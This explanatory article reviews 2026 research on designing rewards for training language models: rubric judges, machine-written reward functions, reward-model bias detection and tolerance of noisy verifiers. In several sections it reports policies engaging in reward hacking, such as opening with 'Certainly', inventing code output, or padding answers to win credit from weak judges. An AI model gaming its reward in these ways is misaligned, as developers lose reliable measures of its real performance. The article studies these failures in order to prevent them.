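Rewarding only steps beat rewarding only answers by 10 points. The advantage came partly from extra information, since the step reward used the worked solutions and the answer reward used only their last line. To reward steps on new problems, a developer would need a similar solution for each one.

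The paper's results table contradicts its abstract's claim that rewarding steps also produced more valid reasoning. On a sample of 45 questions, the reasoning was valid in 10 cases after training on steps alone and in 18 after training on answers alone. The step-trained policy also deviated more from the expected number of steps. Putting 0.1 of the weight on the answer raised the number of valid cases to 27. The sample is small, but it suggests that a policy can earn reward for correct calculations without connecting them into a sound argument.

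The best mixture seems to depend on the task. In this experiment, a weight of 0.1 on steps did worse than no weight. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), rewarding outcomes alone made a model worse at abductive reasoning (working back from observations to an explanation) than it was before reinforcement learning, and a weight of 0.2 on steps was enough to reverse that decline.

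### A diagnosis for each requirement

Developers can also divide a reward by both quality and position. In *FaithMed* (2026), a judge scores each step of medical reasoning on the criteria relevant to it, and the software compares that step with others taken in similar situations. In the more elaborate version of *V-Rubrics*, the judge quotes the sentence behind its verdict on each criterion, and the credit for that criterion applies only to the text up to the end of that sentence.

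Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, went further with a model that writes small interactive web applications. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code and checks it against a list of requirements. For each failed requirement, it reports how serious the failure is and quotes the lines that seem responsible.

The reward begins with thresholds. Code with serious syntax errors earns 0, and code that the judge expects to fail when run earns 0.1, however good the design. Anything better earns

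$$R = 0.2 + 0.8\,(1 - P)$$

where *P* is the sum of the penalties, capped just below 1. A missing core feature costs 0.35, and a minor flaw in the display costs 0.02. A budgeting application that can't delete entries and has a slightly misplaced label would earn 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.63 = 0.70.

The diagnoses then change how strongly training acts on each part of the code. In a response with a negative advantage, the lines the judge marked as faulty get three times the usual weight, and related code gets one and a half times. In a response with a positive advantage, the marked lines keep their normal weight and the rest gets slightly more. The rule differs because a response with a bug can still be the best in its group, and tripling the weight on the bug would then reinforce it.

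| Training | Pass rate on MiniAppBench |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples only | 26.85% |
| Reward of 1 only if the code meets every requirement | 27.00% |
| Graded reward | 33.00% |
| Graded reward, always discouraging blamed lines | 37.00% |
| Graded reward, with the rule above | 41.25% |

The graded reward added 6 points over the all-or-nothing reward, and the diagnoses added another 8. Each figure is an average of eight evaluations, which doesn't capture the variation between training runs. Part of the gain from the diagnoses may have come from giving bad responses more influence overall. Tripling the weight on randomly chosen lines instead would test how much of the gain depends on the judge identifying the right ones.

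A language model wrote the requirements for the 3,626 training prompts, following rules that people had set, so people don't need to grade individual applications. A developer can change the requirements, the penalties and the weights on blamed code. Jin and colleagues measured the overall effect of the diagnoses but did not vary the penalties, so it is unclear whether raising the penalty for one kind of failure would make that failure rarer. Compared with fine-tuning alone, the method raised the pass rate in five of six kinds of application but lowered it from 31.6% to 24.1% for tools.

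### Explaining an existing reward model

A developer who already has a learned reward model can try to work out which qualities affect its single score. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to do this. Given two responses and the reward model's preference, the explainer proposes features that might explain the preference, such as a friendlier tone. Another model tests each proposal by adding the feature to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if the edits raise the lower score and reduce the higher one. The researchers then trained the explainer to prefer explanations that pass.

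For one reward model, 48% of the trained explainer's proposals passed both tests, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's. More than half still failed, so a developer should test an explanation before acting on it.

Unlike the bias tests by Fein and colleagues, the explanations let the researchers look for biases without listing suspected ones in advance. From 50 pairs of responses, they identified six biases, including preferences for padding, polished wording and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. Somebody still has to decide which preferences are faults. A range of uncertainty is useful when the evidence supports it, but in the paper's example the response adds a confidence level of 80–90% that nothing in the prompt justifies.

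GPT-4o created training data to correct a reward model by rewriting responses that people had rejected so that they showed one of the biases. The reward model then trained on the rewritten pairs, learning to prefer the better response even when the other showed the bias. A control version was trained on the same amount of ordinary comparison data. The table gives accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests whether reward models resist superficial or misleading responses.

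| Reward model | Before | Ordinary comparisons | Targeted comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, on Llama 3 | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork, on Qwen3 1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Ordinary data produced more than half of the improvement in every case, and the strongest model gained only about 1 point in total. Accuracy on a general benchmark changed by less than 2 points in either direction. The method needs no human labels beyond an existing set of comparisons, and it lets a developer choose which biases to train against. The correction wasn't always precise, since the Skywork model became slightly worse at resisting flattery. He and colleagues tested the corrected reward models only on benchmarks, so it is not yet known whether policies trained with them would behave better.

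## Rewards written and revised by machines

Writing and editing rewards by hand takes skilled people's time, so researchers have tried using language models instead. The best-known early example is Eureka, a 2023 system for simulated robots. GPT-4 wrote a batch of reward functions as short programs, and the software trained a robot with each one and measured how well the robot performed. GPT-4 then used the results to write the next batch. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search over hundreds of candidates, which was practical because graphics processors can run many simulations at once. In many cases the resulting rewards were as good as ones experts had designed, according to *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, 2026).

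The same loop takes far more compute for a language model, because testing a reward means training the policy with it. Raoof and colleagues needed roughly 1,100 processor-hours for their main run, so testing 50 rewards at that rate would take about 55,000. It is also harder to tell which reward worked best. A simulator can measure how far a robot ran, but a developer who wants tactful letters needs a judge to score the trained policies, and the search will then favour whatever that judge scores highly.

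### Searching for a reward function

Ahmadi and colleagues made the loop affordable by using a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, which have known answers. Each round has four steps:

1. Kimi K2, a large Chinese language model, sees 20 training problems with their answers and writes ten reward functions in Python. After the first round it also sees a ranking of the earlier rewards.
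2. Software discards any function that imports forbidden code, crashes or returns the wrong type of output.
3. The policy trains for 500 GRPO steps with each remaining function, which takes 40 to 50 minutes on one graphics processor.
4. The trained policy answers the 1,319 test questions, and its score determines the reward's place in the ranking.

Five rounds of the search produced 50 rewards in about 40 hours. Three hand-written rewards, two for format and one for the correct answer, stayed active throughout, so the search was only for useful additions to a reward people had already designed.

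| Rewards added to the hand-written ones | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 43.8% |
| Best single reward | 64.9% |
| Best combination of five | 66.0% |
| Five drawn at random from the 50 | 2.4% |

The best single reward gives 3 points for reasoning with at least three lines, 2 for two lines and 1 for one, without checking the answer. A policy could exploit it by padding its reasoning, but Ahmadi and colleagues found little sign of that. Correct responses averaged 6.5 lines and incorrect ones 5.5, and a larger share of the lines in correct responses contained arithmetic.

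Some of the improvement may come from formatting. An answer counts only if the policy puts it between the right tags. Under a looser rule that accepts a number elsewhere in the response, the score of the policy trained on a combination of three rewards rose from 58.5% to 67.7%, level with the larger combinations. The published comparison of the two rules leaves out the policy trained on the hand-written rewards alone, so misplaced tags could also explain part of that policy's low score.

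The paper credits the gain to showing Kimi K2 the ranking, but the evidence for this is weak. The ranking uses an F1 score, which in this setup is accuracy *a* rescaled as 2*a*/(1 + *a*). The average F1 rose from 0.596 in the first round to 0.632 in the fifth. The hand-written rewards alone scored 0.609, so adding a first-round reward lowered the score slightly on average. One reward from the second round reached 0.779 and the best from the fifth reached 0.787, a smaller gap than the typical variation when the researchers retrained their best combination. A better test would have Kimi K2 write 50 rewards without seeing any ranking and then combine the best five. The researchers also chose the winners on the same test questions they used to report the results, which probably inflates the scores a little.

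The random combination failed mainly because it included one of three rewards that had ruined training on their own:

- One gave 5 points for a correct answer with no more than 30 words of reasoning, and less for longer reasoning. The policy almost stopped reasoning and guessed, and accuracy fell to 3.0%.
- Another subtracted a point if the correct answer appeared anywhere in the reasoning, to discourage copying. The policy learned to avoid the right number, and accuracy fell to 5.5%.
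- The last gave 3 points for reasoning of 100 to 400 characters and subtracted 1 otherwise. The policy cut its working short on harder problems, and accuracy fell to 9.4%.

All three passed the software checks, which test only whether the code runs safely and returns numbers. A careful reader would probably have caught the second one.

### Diagnosing a bad reward

Wang and colleagues studied how such rewards fail, using grid worlds and simulated robots instead of language models. They found two common errors. The first is that small repeated bonuses outweigh the reward for finishing the task. In a task called DoorKey, an agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. One reward for this task gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. The second error is that the model writing the reward gets details of the environment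 wrong, for example by mixing up the numbers that stand for different actions.

The repair method trains the agent briefly and applies simple rules to the results. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time, the software flags possible reward hacking. The language model then receives its old code, the scores and the flag, and writes a new version, up to three times. The table compares this with weaker forms of feedback on DoorKey and a related task, KeyCorridor.

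| Feedback to the model writing the reward | DoorKey success | KeyCorridor success |
|---|---|---|
| None (one attempt) | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Scores only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Scores and a general list of common errors | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Scores, the list and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Much of the gain came from the general list, which a developer could include in the first prompt. When Wang and colleagues did that and also described the environment fully, repair added much less. They compared a single attempt with repair for three language models on both tasks. The average change ranged from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 15.7, and none of the six changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Ten runs per comparison may have been too few to detect a useful effect. But a simpler method with the same budget did at least as well as repair on average.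 It involved writing two rewards, keeping the better one and revising it twice.

The diagnosis can also make a reward worse. In some of the robot tasks, the goal is to run fast and success is not defined, so the software recorded a success rate of zero every time. This led it to warn of reward hacking in every round, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. On one of these tasks, the repaired rewards produced an average score of 525, compared with 882 for the environment's ordinary reward with the same total amount of training. An automatic repair for a language model's reward would have the same problem on any task without an independent measure of success.

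### An agent that picks the reward

A search like Ahmadi and colleagues' finds one reward for one kind of task. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains on mathematics, programming, translation and conversation together, and has an agent powered by GPT-5 assign a reward to each query. The agent first checks its library for a suitable one. If there is none, it can search the model-sharing site Hugging Face for a reward model, read the documentation and write the code to run it. It can also list up to five ways to check the answer with a program, then write a program for the best one. New rewards go into the library after an automatic check.

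| Source of the reward | Llama 3.1 8B, average score | Qwen3 8B, average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.8 | 29.1 |
| Rewards that the researchers chose for each task | 33.6 | 44.4 |
| GPT-5 as the judge for everything | 39.9 | 45.9 |
| RLAR | 41.7 | 47.2 |

The paper's headline gains of 10.4% and 61.9% are relative to the models before training. RLAR's lead over the GPT-5 judge is only 1.8 points for Llama and 1.3 for Qwen, less than the 2.0-point difference between Raoof and colleagues' repeated runs. Formatting probably inflates the gain for Qwen. Its GSM8K score rose from 32.0% to 93.7%, accounting for 6.9 points of its 18-point average gain. That benchmark requires four hash marks before the answer, and policies trained with any one of three ready-made reward models scored 0% on it because they used another dataset's format.

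RLAR's clearer advantage is that it needs less computation. It used 23.7 million tokens and 72 processor-hours, while training with the GPT-5 judge used about 120 million tokens and 288 processor-hours.

The agent rarely used the programs it had written. It sent 96.4% of queries to learned reward models, and more than half of all queries to the general-purpose one that the library started with. Mathematics and programming made up about half of the training prompts, so many queries that a program could have checked apparently went to a learned model instead. The policies still did worse on mathematics and programming when Feng and colleagues removed the programs.

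They also tested how well an agent chooses among 50 reward models on 400 RewardBench 2 questions. With GPT-5.1, its choices were right 90.4% of the time, compared with 87.2% for the best single model and 78.4% for random choice. A perfect chooser would have reached 93.5%. The agent beat the best single model by only 13 questions, but the result suggests that reward models have different strengths that an agent can partly recognise. The agent relies on developers' descriptions of their own models, though, and the researchers acknowledge that misleading documentation could lead it to choose badly.

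### Testing a reward before using it

RLAR checks only that a generated program runs on a made-up example and returns a number, so a program that gave every answer zero would pass. *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a system from Huawei, tests much more thoroughly. Its tasks are office jobs such as compiling a weekly report from spreadsheets, where an agent can produce a well-presented report with the wrong completion rate.

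Three language models draft requirements from the task alone and revise them after seeing three attempts at it. Another component turns each requirement into a check, which may be a program or instructions for a judge. Each check returns evidence and a verdict, such as "expected 78%, observed 92%: fail".

The system then tests its own checks by creating examples that should pass, examples with a deliberate error, and near misses. Other language models label these examples without seeing the checks. When a check gets an example wrong, the system repairs the check. It accepts a repair only if the repair fixes at least one failure, every example judged correctly before is still judged correctly, and every example gets a verdict. The reward then stays fixed while the agent revises its work.

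On 50 office tasks, the share the agent completed successfully in all three runs rose from 45% to 54%. On 104 tasks from a second benchmark, it rose from 78.4% to 83.7%. Average scores rose by 1.2 points on the first set and 2.0 on the second, though the 1.2-point gain could be due to chance. The system uses many more model calls than a single attempt, and the researchers did not compare it with a simpler method using the same amount of computing. They also did not train a policy with these rewards, so the results show only that the checks help an agent correct and select its own work.

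The paper reports that the rewards agree with the benchmarks' own graders on 82.3% and 80.5% of pairs of attempts. It counts a pair as agreement unless the reward reverses the grader's order, including when the reward ties the two attempts, so a reward that scored every attempt the same would get 100%.

### Rubrics based on research

A model that writes a rubric from memory may leave out relevant facts. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) have an agent first run several rounds of web searches to collect facts, requirements and common mistakes related to the question, then condense them into short criteria. The reward is the share of criteria that a judge marks as met.

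They trained the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 prompts per round and varied only the source of the rubrics. In three versions, the policy wrote its own rubrics, and each round started with the policy from the previous round. The table averages scores on three benchmarks of research with search tools and three multiple-choice tests of expert knowledge.

| Source of the rubrics | Research tasks | Expert knowledge |
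|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 48.4 | 68.8 |
| Existing benchmarks' own criteria | 51.0 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5 | 51.3 | 69.7 |
| Gemini | 51.1 | 72.0 |
| The policy, first round | 48.7 | 72.8 |
| The policy, second round | 49.0 | 71.4 |
| The policy, third round | 49.4 | 73.0 |

The generated rubrics did at least as well as the benchmarks' criteria in most cases, which is good for developers who can't pay experts. The policy's own rubrics improved its scores on knowledge tests by about 4 points but hardly helped with research. This may be because they had about 10 criteria each, while GPT-5's had about 24. The experiment varied who wrote the rubrics but didn't isolate the effect of the web searches.

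Mei and colleagues then deliberately trained a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, for too many rounds. Its average score on research tasks had fallen from 51.3 to 22.7 by the fourth round, and training failed completely in the fifth. Each policy learned superficial ways to exploit its rubrics and then wrote the rubrics for the next round, so the errors accumulated.

They found that a jump in the share of rewards that are either 0 or at least 0.99 is a warning sign. The share was 9.6% in the first round, 5.4% in the second and 19.5% in the third, one round before the collapse. They recommend stopping when it exceeds 15% or twice the previous round's value, whichever is higher. A 14-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. The rule is easy to apply, but it is based on only two models and can detect only errors that push rewards to the extremes. It could miss a rubric that contains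 a factual error but produces an ordinary spread of scores.

### Training the rubric writer and the judge

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to improve rubrics. The method starts with pairs of responses, with one in each pair marked as better. One model writes a rubric from the prompt alone, and another uses it to judge which response is better. When the judge picks the marked response, the model in training receives a reward of 1.

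Xu and colleagues train the rubric writer and the judge in turn, keeping each prompt's rubric fixed while the judge learns and the judge fixed while the writer learns. If both trained at once, the judge would have to adapt to shifting rubrics, and the writer's reward would depend on a shifting judge. The judge goes first because the writer can't learn much from verdicts that are still erratic. They also prove that the writer's updates are noisier than the judge's, under an assumption about the relative size of the two models' updates. They report an average gain of 4.7% on reward-model benchmarks and consistent improvements in policies trained with the system.

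The reward for the model that writes the criteria depends only on whether the judge picks the right response. A false or irrelevant criterion earns full credit if it happens to lead to the right choice, as with the unsound judges that Lai and colleagues studied. Criteria from a trained writer therefore still need checking, even when they are readable.

Other methods change the rubric during the policy's own training. Motwani and colleagues added a new criterion for fiction every 100 steps. Feng and colleagues at Huawei report that EvoRubrics, another 2026 method, updates its rubrics at every step. A changing rubric gives the policy less time to exploit any one weakness, but it makes the reward harder to interpret. Suppose a response meets six of ten criteria and earns 0.6. If the next version of the rubric drops two of the criteria it failed, the same response earns 0.75. GRPO can still compare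 rollouts fairly if the same version scores the whole group, but a rising average reward no longer shows that the policy is improving.

### What people still have to do

None of these systems starts without human input, and they differ in what they use to test a reward.

| System | What it starts from | How it tests a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmadi and colleagues' search | Problems with answers, and three hand-written rewards | Trains a policy and scores its answers |
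| RLAR | Reference answers, some of them written by GPT-5 | Checks that the code runs and fits its description |
| Reward Engine | The task, its files and three attempts | Uses examples that language models write and label |
| Xu and colleagues' rubric writer | Pairs of responses with one marked as better | Compares the judge's choice with the marked one |

Ahmadi and colleagues' search has the most reliable test, because a known answer shows whether a reward helped, but it applies to tasks that developers could already reward with a simple comparison. Reward Engine needs the least human input, but it relies on language models to decide what is correct. Its developers did not measure how accurate those labels are, and they point out that the repair rule protects wrong labels as much as correct ones. Its three drafting models can also all miss the same requirement, which leaves the later tests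 no check to examine.

Automation can still save a lot of work, even if people check everything. GPT-5's rubrics for 1,000 prompts contain about 24,000 criteria. An expert who checked one criterion a minute would need about 400 hours, while writing the rubrics by hand would take 2,000 hours at the two hours per prompt assumed earlier for HealthBench. The saving is smaller if the expert has to look up the source of each criterion. An expert who only reads the existing criteria may also not notice that others are missing. A policy that writes its own rubrics produces a new set to check each round. In Mei and colleagues' experiment, three rounds produced about 31,000 criteria in total for the same 1,000 prompts.

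How often a reward changes also affects how easily another team can examine it. Eureka and Reward Engine keep the reward fixed while it is in use, so a saved copy records what the system was optimising. If the reward changes at every step, the developer has to save each version along with the rollouts it scored. Publishing all of these would let another team audit the run, but repeating it would be harder when the rubrics depend on the policy's responses, because a second run produces different responses and therefore different rubrics.

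One of Mei and colleagues' control experiments suggests a way around this. They trained a separate copy of the starting model on each round's rubrics. The third round's rubrics alone gave nearly the same results as the full sequence of rounds. A developer could therefore let a system revise its rubrics for several rounds, have people check the final set, and train the released policy on that set alone.

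## How accurate a reward has to be

The most accurate judges cost far more to run than weaker ones. Developers could avoid much of this expense if policies learned well from rewards that are often wrong. A verifier errs when it credits a bad response (a false positive) or rejects a good one (a false negative). Several studies from 2026 measured how much harm these errors do, and their results seem at first to conflict.

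### Learning from corrupted test results

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) deliberately corrupted an accurate reward. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, with three unit tests per problem and 16 rollouts per group. The reward was the share of tests that a program passed. Each time a problem came up, they swapped passes and failures for every test result in its group with a fixed probability. They then scored the policies on 90 other problems using the true results. Each row of the table averages three to six training runs.

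| Groups with reversed results | Score late in training |
|---|---|
| None | 89.0% |
| 10% | 88.4% |
| 20% | 88.4% |
| 30% | 87.0% |
| 40% | 80.6% |
| 50% | 35.5% |

The untrained model scored 48.7%, so the policy made nearly all of the usual progress even with 30% of groups reversed. The small differences are uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for the 20% row runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

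Reversing a group's rewards reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is

$$\mathbb{E}[A'] = (1-p)A + p(-A) = (1 - 2p)\,A$$

At 20% noise, eight visits in ten push the policy the right way and two push it the wrong way, which leaves a net push 60% as large as with correct rewards. At 50%, the pushes cancel. The policy could still learn to include a block of code from the corrupted groups, because the software gave a reward of −0.25 to responses without one at every noise level. Where the policy improved, some of the gain may therefore come from learning the format.

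Reversing whole groups is also mild noise, since a rate of 10% leaves 90% of groups untouched. When the software reversed individual rollouts at the same rate, only about 19% of groups (0.9¹⁶) would have had no errors, and the best score during training averaged 86.4% instead of 89.1%.

The errors of real judges differed from random noise. Plesner and colleagues also had language models read each program and predict which tests it would pass. They trained one policy with a 30-billion-parameter judge and one with a 4-billion-parameter judge. The first policy's score peaked at 87.1%. The second's peaked early at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the reward from its judge kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the true passes, but the smaller one was wrong more often when it reported a pass.

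### Twelve judges for medicine, law and finance

The same three researchers and a colleague then tested rubric judges in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. All four work at Handshake AI, which sells training data. They used more than 11,000 hours of H100 processor time to train Qwen3 models on HealthBench and PRBench, a benchmark of legal and financial questions with rubrics. They screened 52 models as judges and used 12 of them to train policies. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 then graded the policies on new tasks from the same benchmarks.

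The study gives prices for grading 1,000 HealthBench responses. The last column scales them to the 96,000 rollouts in one of its training runs. The actual cost would be higher because responses grew longer during training.

| Judge | 1,000 responses | 96,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $133.20 | $12,800 |
| GPT-5.5 | $99.70 | $9,600 |
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.77 | $74 |
| Gemma 4 26B | $0.45 | $43 |
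| GPT oss 20B | $0.08 | $8 |

Most of the difference in cost comes from the price per token. Claude Opus cost 296 times as much as Gemma 4 26B but processed only 3.9 times as many tokens, even though it graded one criterion at a time and the cheaper models graded up to three.

Gemma 4 26B was the best-value judge. Across the three subjects, 8-billion-parameter policies trained with it scored on average 1 point below those trained with the best judge for each test. They achieved 95% of the available improvement at an estimated grading cost 98.8% lower than with the expensive judges. Choosing the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy saved 99.7% but lost 2.7 points on average. On the full HealthBench test, it lost 6.2 points, more than half of the available improvement.

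The researchers chose Gemma 4 26B after seeing how its policies turned out, so a developer with a different task might not have picked it or gotten these savings. The researchers also never trained a policy with any of the three expensive judges, so it's unknown whether a $12,800 judge would have produced a better policy.

How often a judge agreed with the expensive judges did not reliably predict how well it trained a policy. The table shows results on the harder HealthBench tasks.

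| Judge used in training | Agreement with the expensive judges | 8B policy | 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 16% | 8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 34% | 26% |
| GPT oss 20B | 81% | 28% | 21% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 34% | 27% |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 8% | 6% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 29% | 19% |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 21% | 3% |

The expensive judges agreed with one another on only 84 to 91% of criteria, so Gemma 4 31B's agreement with them was close to the practical maximum. Qwen3 8B agreed with them fairly often, but it still ruined every policy it trained, and the researchers could not determine why. LFM2 24B was hardly better than guessing. The smallest policy trained with it ended up writing responses of about one token, but the 8-billion-parameter policy improved. Random rewards can also improve Qwen models, so without a random-reward run for comparison, it isn't clear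 how much the policies learned from any of these judges.

The results were less encouraging for a small policy. On a test that mixed ordinary and hard HealthBench tasks, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 29% before training. Training with seven of the eleven judges that had completed runs, including both GPT oss models, lowered its score, while training with Gemma 4 26B raised it to 32%. Each judge generally had only one run, so some of the losses may be due to chance, but a judge that suits one policy may not suit a smaller one.

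### Why consistent mistakes do more damage

Suppose a policy writes 100 responses, 50 right and 50 wrong. Five of the right ones and five of the wrong ones end with a confident line. One judge accepts all the right responses and a random 10% of the wrong ones. Another accepts all the right responses and every response that ends with a confident line. Each accepts five wrong responses on average, so their expected accuracy is the same.

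The first judge gives responses 0.55 on average whether or not they have the closing line, so training doesn't favour the line. The second always gives 1 to responses with the line and averages 0.5 for the others, so training makes the line more common. The next table shows what happens as the line becomes more common, if half of the responses remain right.

| Responses with the closing line | Wrong responses accepted by the first judge | Wrong responses accepted by the second judge |
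|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 100% | 10% | 100% |

The first judge's mistakes are spread across all kinds of responses, so they mostly cancel out over many groups. Right answers still earn 0.9 more than wrong ones on average, and the policy keeps learning. By the last row, the second judge gives every response a reward of 1, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from.

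*Checking the Checkers* gives the general rule for random mistakes. If a verifier accepts a share *a* of wrong responses and rejects a share *b* of right ones, the average difference in reward between right and wrong responses is 1 − *a* − *b*. A judge with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives therefore keeps 70% of the signal. The rule can't be used to predict how much noise a particular policy will tolerate. The review cites experiments in which a Qwen model lost about 4 points with rewards flipped for 40% of questions, while Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30%.

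Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the effect of consistent mistakes in the reward. They trained small models on sums with long decimals, with a program checking responses against the right answers, and added one kind of error to the checking at a time. Random errors mostly slowed learning. When the program also accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the policy learned to start with that word, and its accuracy stalled at about 64%, compared with 86% under correct rewards. When the word was "python", the policy began writing code it could not run and inventing the output, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero. The second error did more harm because inventing a program's output interferes with arithmetic, while starting with "Certainly" doesn't.

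Consistent false negatives did less harm. In one test, the program rejected every answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly every correct answer. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual. Rejecting all answers on some topic would be worse, because the policy could not avoid rejection by answering differently.

A lower error rate did not guarantee a better result. In another test, Egashira and colleagues used a grading program that accepted answers slightly too high or too low, and accuracy stalled. When the program accepted near misses on only one side, it made fewer mistakes at the start, but the policies ended up worse. The one-sided errors probably taught them to overestimate or underestimate.

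Developers also can't assume that a rare pattern is harmless. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Prime Intellect, a company that offers hosted training, gave a 1-billion-parameter model a hidden reward for using the word "Tuesday" in stories about a forest. The word appeared in 0.16% of stories before training and 47.7% after 100 steps. Egashira and colleagues found that rare patterns tended to fade if they accompanied wrong answers, so the greater risk comes from habits that barely reduce the policy's reward.

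### A weak judge over a long run

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* followed this process with real judges. Its researchers work at Scale AI, which also sells training data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, using GPT-4o mini as a weak judge in one pair of runs and GPT oss 120B as a strong judge in another. GPT-4o mini agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT oss 120B agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in both domains.

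Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Subject and judge | Share of new credit the panel rejected |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 15–21%, no upward trend |
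| Science, strong judge | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak medical run, about two thirds of the new credit was for things the panel agreed the response had not done. The true share may be higher, since the count excluded any credit on which even one panel member dissented. The share also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points when the researchers trained larger policies, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters.

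On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% and finished at 31.6%.

The judges made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They gave full credit when a response met only part of a criterion, credited points that a response implied but never stated, and accepted something related to what the criterion asked for instead of the thing itself. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in similar proportions.

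The difference between the judges looks smaller when expert grades are the reference. On responses that medical and science experts had graded, the strong judge scored about 80 on a 0-to-100 scale of agreement, the same as the panel's members. The weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. A developer comparing those numbers before training could easily decide the cheaper judge was good enough.

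### What the rubric leaves out

The strong judge applied the rubrics well, but the rubrics themselves had faults. The three panel models compared responses from the strong medical run with the untrained model's. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show how the responses had changed.

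| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that rewarded a response for containing something, and less than 9% was on avoiding errors or other faults. Training on these rubrics lengthened the policy's answers from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and they made more false claims because they made more claims overall. Even a perfectly accurate judge would have kept rewarding the additions, because the rubrics barely penalised their faults.

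The comparison without a rubric used standards on which the trained policy was weakest. The judges were instructed to rate conciseness, pay special attention to false claims, and rate a long list with several errors lower than a short, accurate answer. These standards are reasonable, but they keep the comparison from being a neutral measure of quality. In addition, no doctors compared the responses.

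The effect was weaker on HealthBench, where the same policy's overall rating fell by 0.24. A stronger judge also reduced the drop in ratings with the same rubrics. In a comparison of all four runs, the overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 after training with the strong one.

### Reading the results together

The two companies' studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Both found that very weak judges do harm and that some affordable ones work. GPT oss 120B, the strong judge in the Scale AI study, is cheap by the standards of *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. In that paper's screening test, grading the same set of responses under the same settings cost 8 cents with GPT oss 120B and $1.43 with Claude Opus.

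The two studies' accuracy figures aren't directly comparable because the studies used different rubrics, responses and reference models. GPT oss 20B agreed with the reference models on about 90% of criteria in Scale AI's study but on 81 to 84% in Handshake AI's HealthBench tests. GPT-4o mini, which scored 83% in medicine in Scale AI's study, would therefore probably score below Gemma 4 26B's 79% in Handshake AI's tests.

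The length of training may matter even more. Five passes through Scale AI's medical prompts with 16 rollouts each come to about a million rollouts, ten times as many as in a Handshake AI run on HealthBench. The policy trained with the weak judge was still improving on HealthBench after 400,000 rollouts, so a Handshake AI run with the same problem could have ended long before the decline began.

The Handshake AI study also could not detect what its rubrics omitted. It tested policies on new tasks, but the rubrics for those tasks came from the same benchmarks and probably had the same gaps. Its policies also showed signs of padding their answers. On the legal and financial tasks, average response length rose from about 2,000 tokens to 4,900, close to the 5,000-token limit, which cut off between 35% and 96% of responses by the end of training. The researchers could not tell useful detail from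 padding and did not have anyone compare the responses without a rubric.

Cheap judges are therefore reasonable for a short run with a well-tested rubric but risky for a long run that nobody checks. Both companies benefit from their conclusions, since cheap grading makes rubrics more affordable to use and evidence that rubrics have gaps gives customers a reason to buy better ones. The experiments are still informative, partly because each study includes results that complicate its main claim.

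### Warning signs and what they cost

Response length is easy to record. In the Scale AI medical runs, it grew 4.1 times with the weak judge and 2.8 times with the strong one, and in the worst Handshake AI run it fell to about one token. A sudden change is a good reason to read some responses, but length alone can't show whether the extra text is useful.

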